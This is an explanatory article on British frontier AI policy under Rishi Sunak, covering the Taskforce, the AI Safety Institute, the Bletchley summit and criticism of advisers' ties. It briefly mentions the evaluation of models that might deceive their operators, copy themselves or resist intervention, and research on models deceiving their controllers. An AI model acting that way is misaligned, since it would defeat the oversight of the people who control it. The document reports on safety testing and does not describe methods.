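# The No 10 Policy Unit and UK frontier AI policy under Rishi Sunak

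## The Policy Unit, the Prime Minister's AI advisers and the turn of spring 2023

The Number 10 Policy Unit is a group of advisers in 10 Downing Street who advise the British Prime Minister on policy across government. Harold Wilson set it up in 1974, and later prime ministers have staffed it with political appointees, civil servants or both. Eleanor Shawcross directed it for Rishi Sunak, who was Prime Minister from October 2022 to July 2024. In 2023 Sunak's government made the safety of "frontier AI" a priority, using the term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Ministers set up a taskforce to study such models, held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute (AISI), but they passed no law on frontier AI.

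Several groups of staff with separate jobs work in No 10, so crediting all this to "No 10" does not identify which of them was responsible. Evidence about the Prime Minister or his AI adviser does not by itself show what the Policy Unit did.

### The Unit and its neighbours

James Nation, the Unit's deputy head under Sunak, described its work to Singh (2025) in *James Nation On The Inner Workings Of The British State*. Typically, a Secretary of State writes to the Prime Minister with a proposal. The policy adviser then asks whether it is sensible and fits the government's principles, whether other departments support it (especially the Treasury, if it needs money), and how MPs, interest groups and the opposition will receive it. Nation also took on difficult issues that Sunak wanted resolved before they became a bigger risk. He dealt mainly with domestic policy, while a separate operation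 in No 10 handled foreign affairs. AI involved both, since the government wanted a testing body at home and a summit of foreign governments.

The Prime Minister's private office is a separate body, whose civil servants manage his official business, pass his decisions to departments and report their replies. Nation, who had earlier worked in a minister's private office, described someone in that job as the politician's "conduit with the department". A department has a budget, a large staff, statutory powers and a Secretary of State who answers for it in Parliament. An adviser in No 10 who wants a new public body therefore needs a department to pay for it and run it.

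Many of the senior people around Sunak were special advisers, temporary civil servants whom ministers appoint politically. They need not be impartial, and they lose their posts when the minister leaves. The Cabinet Office's *Special adviser data releases* (2023) list 117 of them across government on 31 March 2023. Sunak had 41, while Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State responsible for AI, had two. Shawcross and Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff, were both in the highest salary band on the list, £140,000 to £144,999. The list does not include advisers' policy areas, so it does not show which of Sunak's advisers, if any, covered AI.

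### Who did what on AI

The public evidence points most strongly to Sunak himself. ACOBA, the committee that advised on jobs taken by former ministers, describes him in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) as "the driving force behind the AI Safety Summit". But the committee was assessing a possible conflict of interest and had no need to divide credit among his staff.

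Among those staff, Henry de Zoete had the clearest brief. A technology entrepreneur, he advised the Prime Minister and the Deputy Prime Minister on AI in 2023 and 2024. According to his official UK government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, he led the UK's AI strategy, including the creation of the institute and the Bletchley summit. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* has nearly the same wording. Such biographies usually rely on information from their subjects, so the two pages are probably not independent sources. De Zoete had been a special adviser to Michael Gove and digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, but his post under Sunak was a civil service position, as Trendall (2026) reported in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. He would therefore not have been on the special adviser list even if he had started by March 2023. Neither biography places him in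 the Policy Unit.

Booth-Smith had a much wider job. The Institute for Government's *Special advisers* counts chiefs of staff among a prime minister's most senior advisers, and the Bennett School's *The Rt Hon Liam Booth-Smith* describes his work as setting priorities and aligning ministers and departments behind a limited number of outcomes. That work presumably came to include AI once Sunak had made it a priority, but neither page attributes a particular AI decision to him. Shawcross was responsible for the Unit's advice, but the public record does not link her to a specific decision on AI either.

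Two men came in from outside to prepare the summit. Matt Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which backs people starting technology companies, and chaired the government's research funding agency ARIA; Jonathan Black was a former senior diplomat. Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023) reported their appointment on 10 August. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) session in November that he had been "just the Prime Minister's representative for the summit" and would leave that week. This understates his role. The magazine TIME credited him in 2024 with helping to design the Taskforce in the spring of 2023, and The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) called him Sunak's AI adviser on 5 June, two months before his formal appointment. Lines of authority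 were unclear even to professional observers. Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a law firm's briefing from the day of the August announcement, listed who in the government was in charge of the event as an open question.

The private office's link to the policy is better documented than the Policy Unit's. The civil servant Oliver Ilott led the office's domestic affairs team as Deputy Principal Private Secretary to the Prime Minister, then became founding director of the institute, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. He had joined the Taskforce as its director by its first progress report in September 2023, which techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* summarised. He thus went from handling Sunak's domestic business to running the body Sunak had called for. There is no public record of what he did about AI while in Downing Street.

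The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) held the money and employed most of the staff. Donelan led it, except for some months in the spring and summer of 2023 when Chloe Smith covered her maternity leave. Sam Cannicott led DSIT's Office for AI, and Cannicott's team worked on establishing the Taskforce, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Sam Cannicott*. Emran Mian, the department's director general for digital technologies, appeared beside Clifford before MPs in November, and Clifford deferred to him on the wider policy agenda. The Taskforce had two lines of accountability. UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce* reported that it would answer directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. In a written statement of 19 September, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), Donelan added that a senior DSIT official oversaw its civil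 servants and reported to the department's permanent secretary, who had to account for the spending. DSIT no longer exists. Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported on 20 July 2026 that Andy Burnham's Downing Street had confirmed its end, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved AI strategy and the institute to the Cabinet Office.

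The public record attributes no decision on frontier AI to the Policy Unit as a body, though advice inside No 10 normally stays unpublished. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) mentions "a small team inside Downing Street" that was working out the terms of access to AI companies' models in June 2023, but names none of its members. Some may have belonged to the Unit. Nation's long interview covers budgets, inflation, migration and the 2024 manifesto but not AI, which is weak evidence either way, because Singh did not ask him about it. It would be surprising if the Unit had played no part, because a new body with £100 million needed the agreement of the Treasury and of a department, and Nation describes that kind of business. But clearing a proposal is a much smaller role than originating it. The present evidence supports the conclusion that people in Downing Street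 drove the policy, but not that the Policy Unit did.

### From growth to guardrails

Sunak created DSIT on 7 February 2023 from parts of the business and culture departments, to turn British science into economic growth (Designing Buildings, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*). Two weeks later Tony Blair and William Hague, former leaders of the Labour and Conservative parties, published *A New National Purpose* through Blair's think tank, the Tony Blair Institute. The paper called for the state to be reorganised around science and technology, and for "sovereign" (nationally controlled) general-purpose AI systems with the computing power to support them.

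James Phillips, who had advised Boris Johnson's No 10 on science and technology, made a more alarmed argument in a March 2023 essay, *Securing Liberal Democratic Control of AGI through UK Leadership*. He urged Britain to act early so that liberal democracies would keep control of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The Taskforce's later remit resembles parts of both texts, but this resemblance is the only evidence that either text influenced it, and Sunak cites neither when he explains the origins of the summit.

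Ministers were still talking mainly about growth. In his Budget of 15 March, the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, promised about £900 million for a supercomputer and other AI research computing. The white paper on AI regulation two weeks later proposed no new regulator. On 24 April the government put £100 million into the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models on which developers build other applications. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (2023) linked the funding to a business event about making Britain the most innovative economy in the world. According to UKAuthority, the Taskforce was to secure sovereign capability and broad adoption of safe and reliable models, with an early focus on public services. Its remit therefore included safety from the start, as a condition of using AI widely.

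On 13 May LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023) reported an interview in which Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist who had advised Downing Street, said that ministers favoured a light touch despite warnings from civil servants that AI could pose an existential threat. The government's tone changed within a week. On his way to the G7 summit in Hiroshima, Sunak told reporters that AI needed "guardrails". On 12 June TIME quoted him warning a technology conference in London about "the most extreme risks of all", and he argued there that a country that wanted to lead on AI had to lead on AI safety.

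Clifford was blunter in public. In early June he told a television interviewer that people could already use AI to create recipes for bioweapons or launch large cyberattacks, The Irish Times reported. But he placed a two-year timescale for computers surpassing human intelligence at the "bullish end of the spectrum".

The government kept its growth agenda as it turned towards AI safety. On 26 May Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, and the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) records that they discussed growth and Britain as a science and technology superpower. The government did not need to create a new body for the turn, because the Taskforce already existed and had funding. Between April and September, the Taskforce's main task changed from helping Britain build and adopt AI to studying the dangers of the most advanced models, and the government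 renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to reflect this.

### The meeting of 24 May 2023

Sunak has dated his change of mind to a Downing Street meeting on 24 May with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which Chloe Smith also attended. In the UK government's official readout, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), published the same day, Sunak calls AI the defining technology of the time and says public confidence depends on having the right guardrails. The group discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", voluntary measures the companies were considering, and possible routes to international cooperation on safety and regulation. They also talked about better public services and scientific breakthroughs. The three executives agreed to help the government keep pace with the technology and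 to work closely with the Taskforce.

TIME published a fuller version in January 2025. In its account, Sunak and his officials met the chief executives and some of their advisers in the cabinet room. They began with the opportunities for the British economy, but Sunak then surprised his guests by saying that he wanted to talk about the risks. According to two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, he wanted to know why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. He invited them to the November summit and got each of them to agree to give the government access to new models before release. The readout contains neither the invitation nor the promise. TIME's account could still be accurate, since a government may well leave an unfinished agreement out of a press notice, and Sunak announced an access commitment on 12 June.

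The declaration's date is harder to reconcile with TIME's account. TIME's description closely matches a one-sentence statement, signed by all three chief executives, that urged the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. But the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit that organised the statement, is dated 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak could have seen the text early, because the Center collected and verified signatures before publishing it. TIME's sources could equally have merged two conversations when recalling them more than a year later. No public evidence settles the matter, so it remains uncertain whether Sunak asked the question as TIME reports it.

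Sunak's and TIME's accounts also conflict over who raised the danger. In TIME's version, Sunak raised it and the three men were taken aback. Sunak recalls instead that they came to warn him, in *AI's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 episode of Tools and Weapons, the podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. They told him that their companies' technology was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders needed to prepare for new risks. He reflected on it overnight and told "the team" the next day, "We need to do something about this."

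The two accounts also differ about the summit. Sunak presents it as a result of the meeting, in which case he could hardly have invited his guests to it that day. Clifford's evidence to MPs fits Sunak's account better, since Clifford placed the decision to hold a summit "in the summer". But Sunak was speaking three years later, by then an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic, and a story in which a leader hears a warning and acts on it flatters everyone involved. It also leaves out the civil servants whose warnings Russell had described eleven days before the meeting. The readout remains the safest guide to what the four men discussed. It shows that existential risk came up, but not who raised it.

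### Chronology, October 2022 to July 2024

- 25 October 2022: Sunak becomes Prime Minister; Shawcross takes over the Policy Unit and Booth-Smith becomes chief of staff.
- 7 February 2023: Sunak creates DSIT, with Donelan as Secretary of State.
- 22 February 2023: The Tony Blair Institute publishes *A New National Purpose*.
- 15 March 2023: Hunt's Budget promises about £900 million for AI and supercomputing.
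- 29 March 2023: DSIT publishes its white paper on AI regulation.
- 24 April 2023: The government announces £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce.
- 19–21 May 2023: G7 leaders meet in Hiroshima and discuss AI.
- 24 May 2023: Sunak meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction-risk statement.
- 7 June 2023: The government announces that Britain will host a summit on AI safety.
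- 12 June 2023: Sunak announces that three AI companies will give early or priority access to their models.
- 18 June 2023: The government names the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce.
- 10 August 2023: Clifford and Black become the Prime Minister's summit representatives.
- 7 September 2023: The Taskforce publishes its first progress report under its new name.
- 26 October 2023: Sunak publishes an official analysis of AI risks, as he says in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023).
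- 1–2 November 2023: The summit meets at Bletchley Park, and the Taskforce becomes AISI.
- 21–22 May 2024: Britain and South Korea host the second summit, in Seoul, with de Zoete as a lead British negotiator.
- 4 July 2024: Labour wins the general election, and Sunak leaves office the next day.

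## The government's case for public testing and an international summit

By autumn 2023, Sunak's government had worked out why it wanted to test AI models itself and involve other governments in the effort. Sunak made the case at the Royal Society on 26 October, six days before the summit opened. Clifford and Mian defended it to MPs on 8 November, six days after the summit closed. Because the two witnesses borrowed Sunak's phrases, their agreement with him is evidence of a settled government line, but little evidence that the three reached the same view independently.

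### The argument

Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022 at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. He expected the models that OpenAI and its rivals would release in 2024 to have had between 10 and 100 times that investment. *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), the UK Government's discussion paper for the summit, had put the development cost of the most capable models at tens of millions of pounds and expected it to reach hundreds of millions or even billions. It also said that the computing power developers used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million over the previous decade.

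More spending would make models more capable, but nobody could say which capabilities they would gain. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. According to the discussion paper, developers can forecast fairly accurately how well a planned model will do this from the computing power and data they intend to use. They can also predict its average score across many tests fairly well, but not its performance on a particular real-world task, and researchers and users often found abilities that testing before release had missed. A company might therefore know that its next model would be better overall without knowing whether it could help someone to plan a biological attack. Clifford thought the danger from the models of 2023 was relatively low, but he was worried about the next generation.

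According to the UK government's transcript, Sunak told the Royal Society that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and could help criminals with cyber-attacks and fraud. In the least likely and most extreme case, he said, people might lose control of AI. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over this and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he thought leaders had a duty to act because the consequences would be so serious and so many developers were themselves giving warnings. This is a good reason to find out more about an unlikely catastrophe, but it does not settle how much a government should spend on one compared with the harms that AI is already doing.

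Sunak argued that companies could not be left to test their own models because they would be "marking their own homework" while competing to build the best models fastest. Clifford said OpenAI had acted responsibly by testing GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, but had no significant rival with a chat interface at the time. By late 2023 it had several, and every further month of testing would delay the release of a new product.

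Sunak overstated the point when he said that only the developers were testing the safety of AI. OpenAI had used a few outside contractors on GPT-4, as Clifford acknowledged, and the non-profit ARC Evals had examined models from both OpenAI and Anthropic before release. DSIT was more careful in the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which said that most evaluations of the leading systems took place inside the companies and that outsiders could not verify the results.

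The government also argued for public testing on national security grounds. Testers need to know a lot about weapons, including state secrets, to judge whether a model gives real help with one. Clifford said that private companies lacked this knowledge of the most extreme cyber and biological threats. This argument applies even to a company with perfect motives, unlike the complaint about companies marking their own homework. Mian added that the science of evaluation was very young, and that the case for public funding is strongest at that stage.

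The government therefore concluded that the state needed its own experts. Sunak had decided against early legislation, and he argued that expertise had to come first. The plan also suited his growth agenda. Clifford wanted the burden of safety to fall on the few companies that could afford to train the largest models, so that small firms building on those models could rely on the checks already done.

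Sunak argued that Britain could not manage the risks alone because AI "does not respect borders". Clifford told MPs that the companies able to train frontier models were all in the United States, London or China. Sunak also thought that governments would struggle to cooperate on the risks until they agreed what those risks were. He therefore proposed an international statement on the risks and a standing source of scientific advice inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

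### Building the Taskforce

The Taskforce predated most of this argument. In April, the UK government announced £100 million for the Taskforce, which it modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, the team that had secured Britain's supply of Covid-19 vaccines. The government planned to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Clifford was to advise the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary on the Taskforce until they found a chair.

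The government chose Ian Hogarth to lead the Foundation Model Taskforce. He had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. By the time the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced his appointment, safety research had become a key focus for the months before the summit. Hogarth agreed to give up his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. In return, he was to have the "delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce so he could make decisions quickly.

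Hogarth's actual authority is less clear. In a note to his first progress report, published on 7 September, he called the Taskforce a start-up that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The Treasury controlled its spending as it did any department's, and DSIT's ordinary conflict-of-interest rules applied to its appointments. Its speed was probably due more to Sunak's evident interest than to any special legal freedom.

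Hogarth's advisory board brought together AI researchers and national security officials. The researchers included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models with human intentions. The government members included a deputy national security adviser, the chief scientific adviser for national security and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, represented people who would use AI in their work. Clifford's role as vice-chair linked the Taskforce to the preparations for the summit.

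Recruitment was the hardest part, because the government could not match AI companies' salaries. When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had interrupted his doctorate to join and had three years' experience. Hogarth measured progress by his researchers' combined years of work on frontier AI, which reached 50 after 11 weeks and 150 by the second progress report on 30 October. The recruits included Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor who became research director, and Jade Leung, who had led work on governance at OpenAI.

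The Taskforce also had 11 partner organisations by then. Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity, for example, and Apollo Research studied whether models might deceive the people controlling them.

Both reports are Hogarth's own account of his work as chair, and he compared them to the updates a start-up sends its investors. Total years of experience measure the expertise the Taskforce had acquired, but not the quality of its tests or the number of people it employed. Hogarth gave a firmer figure the following May, reporting in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* that the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. The department had employed only one a year earlier, and this growth is the best evidence that the government could carry out the first part of its plan.

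Downing Street gave the Taskforce practical help as well as political backing. The Taskforce worked with No10 Data Science, a team of analysts serving the Prime Minister, to get computing power for its researchers. Hogarth also thanked Sunak for releasing Ilott from the private office. Hogarth did not mention the Policy Unit in either report.

### From Taskforce to institute

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in his Royal Society speech, and on 2 November the Taskforce became the institute, with Hogarth still in the chair and the same advisory board. Its work became narrower: the institute continued the Taskforce's safety research, while policy officials in DSIT remained responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, both central to the April announcement.

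The UK Government's founding paper gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It had three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The early evaluations were to cover four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model could help someone to commit cybercrime or make a biological or chemical weapon.
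- **Societal impacts:** bias, manipulation, loss of privacy and damage to democracy.
- **System safety and security:** how easily an attacker could get round a model's safeguards.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene.

DSIT said the institute was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Officials also accepted that evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a model could do. This follows from the government's own argument. If users keep discovering abilities that developers missed, they will sometimes discover abilities that the state's testers missed too. One reason, given in the discussion paper, is that better prompts, new software tools and a little further training can cheaply improve a finished model after it has been tested.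 State testing could make surprises rarer, and the institute's mission was only to "minimise" them.

Ministers and officials tended to omit a condition on the institute's promised funding. Mian told MPs that the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would continue "that funding level" to the end of the decade to create certainty. In the founding paper, the government promised to repeat the 2024–25 amount each year, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much public money. The paper gives no annual figure, but an even split of the £100 million would put the 2024–25 amount at about £50 million. Sunak's claim that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country depends on counting as safety money a sum that ministers had first announced largely for infrastructure and procurement.

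The institute also had priority access to the government's new AI supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* included messages of support from Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, among others. Their support mattered because the institute had no power to demand models and could test only what the companies chose to show it.

### The design of the summit

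The discussion paper was meant to give the delegates a common starting point. It drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, and divided the dangers into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Officials stressed that the paper was not government policy and that it concentrated on the evidence for risks, although some experts thought the risks were exaggerated. It therefore made a case for more research rather than a balanced estimate of the danger. In keeping with the government's growth agenda, the risk officials ranked highest was a loss of public trust that would cost future generations the benefits of AI.

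About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society came to Bletchley Park. On 1 November they met in small groups to discuss four kinds of risk, then what developers, national governments, international bodies and scientists should each do about them. Taskforce researchers opened the sessions on risk with short demonstrations. In one, a model gave less ambitious advice when the user's questions contained hints of a working-class background. Mian admitted that much of the research behind the demonstrations had not yet been peer reviewed.

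China took full part on the first day. Sunak had defended the invitation in advance, arguing that any serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. On 2 November, Donelan chaired a session for ministers from all the countries, including China, while Sunak met a smaller group of governments and then the companies. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) listed the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the United Nations as taking part in person, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining remotely.

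This arrangement led to reports that China had refused to sign up to the testing of models. When the Conservative MP Aaron Bell asked about them, Clifford replied that there had been no disagreement and that the organisers had always intended a session for "like-minded" countries. He said that Chinese companies did not serve Western customers, nor Western companies Chinese ones, and that intrusive security testing required governments that already cooperated on security. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a programme published on 16 October, supports his account, since it already had Sunak convening "a small group" while Donelan met her counterparts. It does not name the group's members, so it cannot prove that the organisers had excluded China by then, but it does show that they planned the split before the summit.

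### What the governments agreed

The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including Britain, and the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said the developers of these models had an especially strong responsibility for safety. They also promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies based on it, though these policies could differ according to each country's laws and circumstances.

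None of this was binding. Clifford called the declaration a communiqué and said that the negotiators had kept it "relatively high-level" to make room for China. He still regarded it as a substantial gain, because before the negotiations the countries had disagreed about what frontier AI was. He told MPs that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. The Institute for Government likewise observed that before the summit nobody could have counted on concrete announcements.

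Some participants went further and suggested that governments should presume certain models dangerous until their makers had proved them safe, or should begin testing while a model was still in training. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) left these ideas for later summits. A smaller group of governments and companies also reached a voluntary agreement on testing models before release.

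The scientific report has lasted better than the rest. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it and supplied the secretariat, and the participating countries nominated experts to advise him. The UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) required him to summarise existing research without making policy recommendations. That restriction made it easier for governments with very different laws to support the report.

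Bell doubted that such a report could keep up with the technology, because 28 countries would take so long to agree. Clifford answered that the next summit was only six months away and that Bengio had committed himself to that deadline. Bengio met the deadline with a first version in May 2024. The full report followed in January 2025 with contributions from 100 experts, according to Greenberg, in *First International AI Safety Report Published Ahead of Summit*. But Bell had a point, because by late 2025 the organisers had concluded that the field was moving too quickly for one report a year and had begun to issue shorter updates, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. Sunak had proposed the project in a speech, and Britain was still running its secretariat more than a year after his government ended. The November 2025 update to the *International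 AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a DSIT address for enquiries.

It was harder to keep the summits to their original purpose. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual meeting within six months, and France a full one after a year. Clifford said both countries had accepted on the understanding that these would be AI safety summits. The Seoul meeting took place on time. The French one took place in February 2025, about three months late, and its hosts called it the AI Action Summit.

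### The American announcements

The United States also made large announcements that week. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered far more than frontier models. On 1 November, while the delegates were at Bletchley, Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London about an American AI safety institute within the Department of Commerce. These announcements could easily give the impression that the United States had overshadowed Sunak's summit and that Britain was following, despite its claims to leadership.

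Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, put a similar point to the two witnesses. Harris had said that the American institute would give regulators technical guidance on matters such as watermarking AI-generated content and preventing discrimination by algorithms. Mian could not yet say whether the British institute would do the same. Clark had also read a draft instruction that gave every American government agency 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer. Donelan had claimed that Britain could move faster because it already had an organisation in place, but Clark told Mian that "we are already behind" on the uses of AI that affected people now.

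Mian disagreed. He said Britain was moving very quickly on safety and its regulators were already using the powers they had. He cited Britain's scheme for recording the government's use of algorithms as an example of progress. Clark pointed out that the scheme was voluntary and had produced six reports in more than a year.

Clifford replied that the two governments were closely aligned. His team had been in touch with the White House and the Department of Commerce every week before the summit, and every day by the end. The order used much the same categories of risk as the British, including misuse and loss of control, and was likewise meant to build enough expertise in government to check the companies' work. He described the speech that Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, gave at Bletchley as a "full-throated endorsement" of British leadership. Her published statement is a little less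 enthusiastic, but in it she said that the two institutes would work "in lockstep".

Clifford was defending a summit he had helped to organise, and Raimondo was a guest at it, but the evidence of cooperation is good. Britain was also ahead in one respect, because it had a working team of researchers when the American institute was still a plan. Agreement between the two governments does not show that they had equal influence. Most of the companies whose models Britain wanted to test were American, and Clifford called the United States the key player outside China. He told Clark that present uses of AI mostly increased the scale of familiar harms, so regulators might need more people and skills but not new powers. Clark called this a fair point, but said the government should check whether regulators had the powers they needed rather than assume that they did. Mian had earlier been unable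 to say whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes.

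## The case that a narrow circle chose the wrong risks

Clark complained that Britain was behind on the uses of AI that already affected people. Journalists and campaigners had been making a stronger version of this complaint since September. They objected to the people around the Taskforce, the risks those people put first and Sunak's reasons for listening to them. A critic could be right about any one of these and wrong about the others.

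### Ties to effective altruism and to AI companies

On 14 September 2023 Politico published Laurie Clarke's article "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". Clarke connected the "doomers", people who feared that AI might destroy humanity, with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Parts of the movement treat AI catastrophe as a leading problem. The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, then investigated the backgrounds of the Taskforce's members. Byline Times also published its findings shortly before the summit, as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

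The Citizens argued that large technology companies gain from talk of a distant apocalypse because it draws attention away from the harm their products do now and helps them shut out newer competitors. Effective altruist funders had paid for much of the research on frontier AI and its risks. If both charges are right, a government that recruited from these two groups would hear the same account of the risks from nearly everyone it asked, and could easily mistake their agreement for a wider consensus.

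Most of the ties are documented. The table lists them with the questions they led The Citizens to ask. Open Philanthropy, which appears twice, was the movement's main grant-maker.

| Person | Documented ties | Question raised by The Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, advisory board | Worked at OpenAI until 2021; advised Open Philanthropy, and lived with its executive director, when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 | Did these links help him onto the Taskforce? |
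| David Krueger, expert researcher | Five grants from effective altruist funders, worth $2.34 million in all; helped Bengio's institute, Mila, to get $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy | Why not choose researchers with a different outlook? |
| Yoshua Bengio, advisory board | Mila received $10 million from Google in three grants from 2016 | Why did Google's money not count against him? |
| Matt Clifford, vice-chair | DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman invested in his company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017 and 2022 | Did his contacts in technology and government win him the job? |

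The Citizens left these questions open but concluded that "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy" explained the summit's agenda. It did not identify any decision that the ties had changed. By December, spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) was declaring outright that "the weirdos have captured Westminster".

Part of the theory does not fit the dates. Sunak met the three chief executives in May and announced the summit on 7 June, but the government did not name the advisory board until September. Christiano and Bengio may have influenced what the Taskforce studied, but their seats on the board cannot explain Sunak's earlier turn towards AI safety. Clifford is more likely to have influenced him, since he was already advising the government that spring. However, Clifford's documented link is to DeepMind's founders rather than to effective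 altruist money, and Hassabis had little need of an intermediary because he attended the May meeting himself.

The companies' direct access to Sunak is much better documented than any influence through the board. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on his later job at Microsoft quotes government records of a meeting with OpenAI on 13 February 2023, more than three months before the Downing Street meeting. It covered the use of AI in public services and included a demonstration of a model. OpenAI apparently used this early access to Sunak to promote its product rather than to warn him about risks.

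A person's ties do not reliably predict his opinions either. Neil Lawrence, one of the best-informed critics of the government's priorities, held the DeepMind chair of machine learning at Cambridge and had worked for Amazon. Few people understood the most advanced models in 2023, and most of them had worked for the companies, taken their money or received grants from people who feared the models. A government that excluded them all would have had very little expertise left. This is a good defence of appointing such people, but it also makes disclosing their ties more important.

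### What Hogarth sold and what the public could check

Hogarth had the most obvious conflict of interest. He said he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, Tech Monitor reported, and some of them made the kind of model or safety tool that the Taskforce would study. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 12 September, he and DSIT's permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, reviewed all his investments and identified those within the Taskforce's scope, and he then began to sell shares. He told the peers that there was "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable shares to take an unpaid job.

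This is fairly strong evidence that Hogarth did not take the post for money. His testimony also fits poorly with the idea that he was there to serve the large AI companies. He complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data had gone into GPT-4, and warned that closed models could help the richest developers stay ahead.

The public, though, had no way to check the sales. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, thought some conflicts of interest were inevitable when government recruits from industry, and suggested that publishing the arrangements would protect Hogarth as much as anyone. Hogarth welcomed scrutiny but wanted to finish the sales first. Munby (2023) then told Stowell on 19 October that the signed statement of his conflicts was commercially sensitive and would stay private. Munby also wrote that she and Hogarth "are putting in place" measures for each holding. Four months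 earlier, the UK Government had said that these measures would take effect from the start of his role.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the first public version, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024), a year later, on 18 October 2024. Sunak had by then been out of office for three months. When Clifford was later advising Keir Starmer's government, DSIT withheld details of Entrepreneur First's investments, again because they were commercially sensitive, according to Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*.

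In its February 2024 report, the Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to their own advantage (SCL, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024). It asked for stronger governance and transparency in DSIT and AISI. The government answered in May that everyone joining the institute's research unit had to declare any conflicts of interest, Computer Weekly reported. These declarations go to the employer, so outsiders cannot examine them.

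### Present harms and the data ethics board

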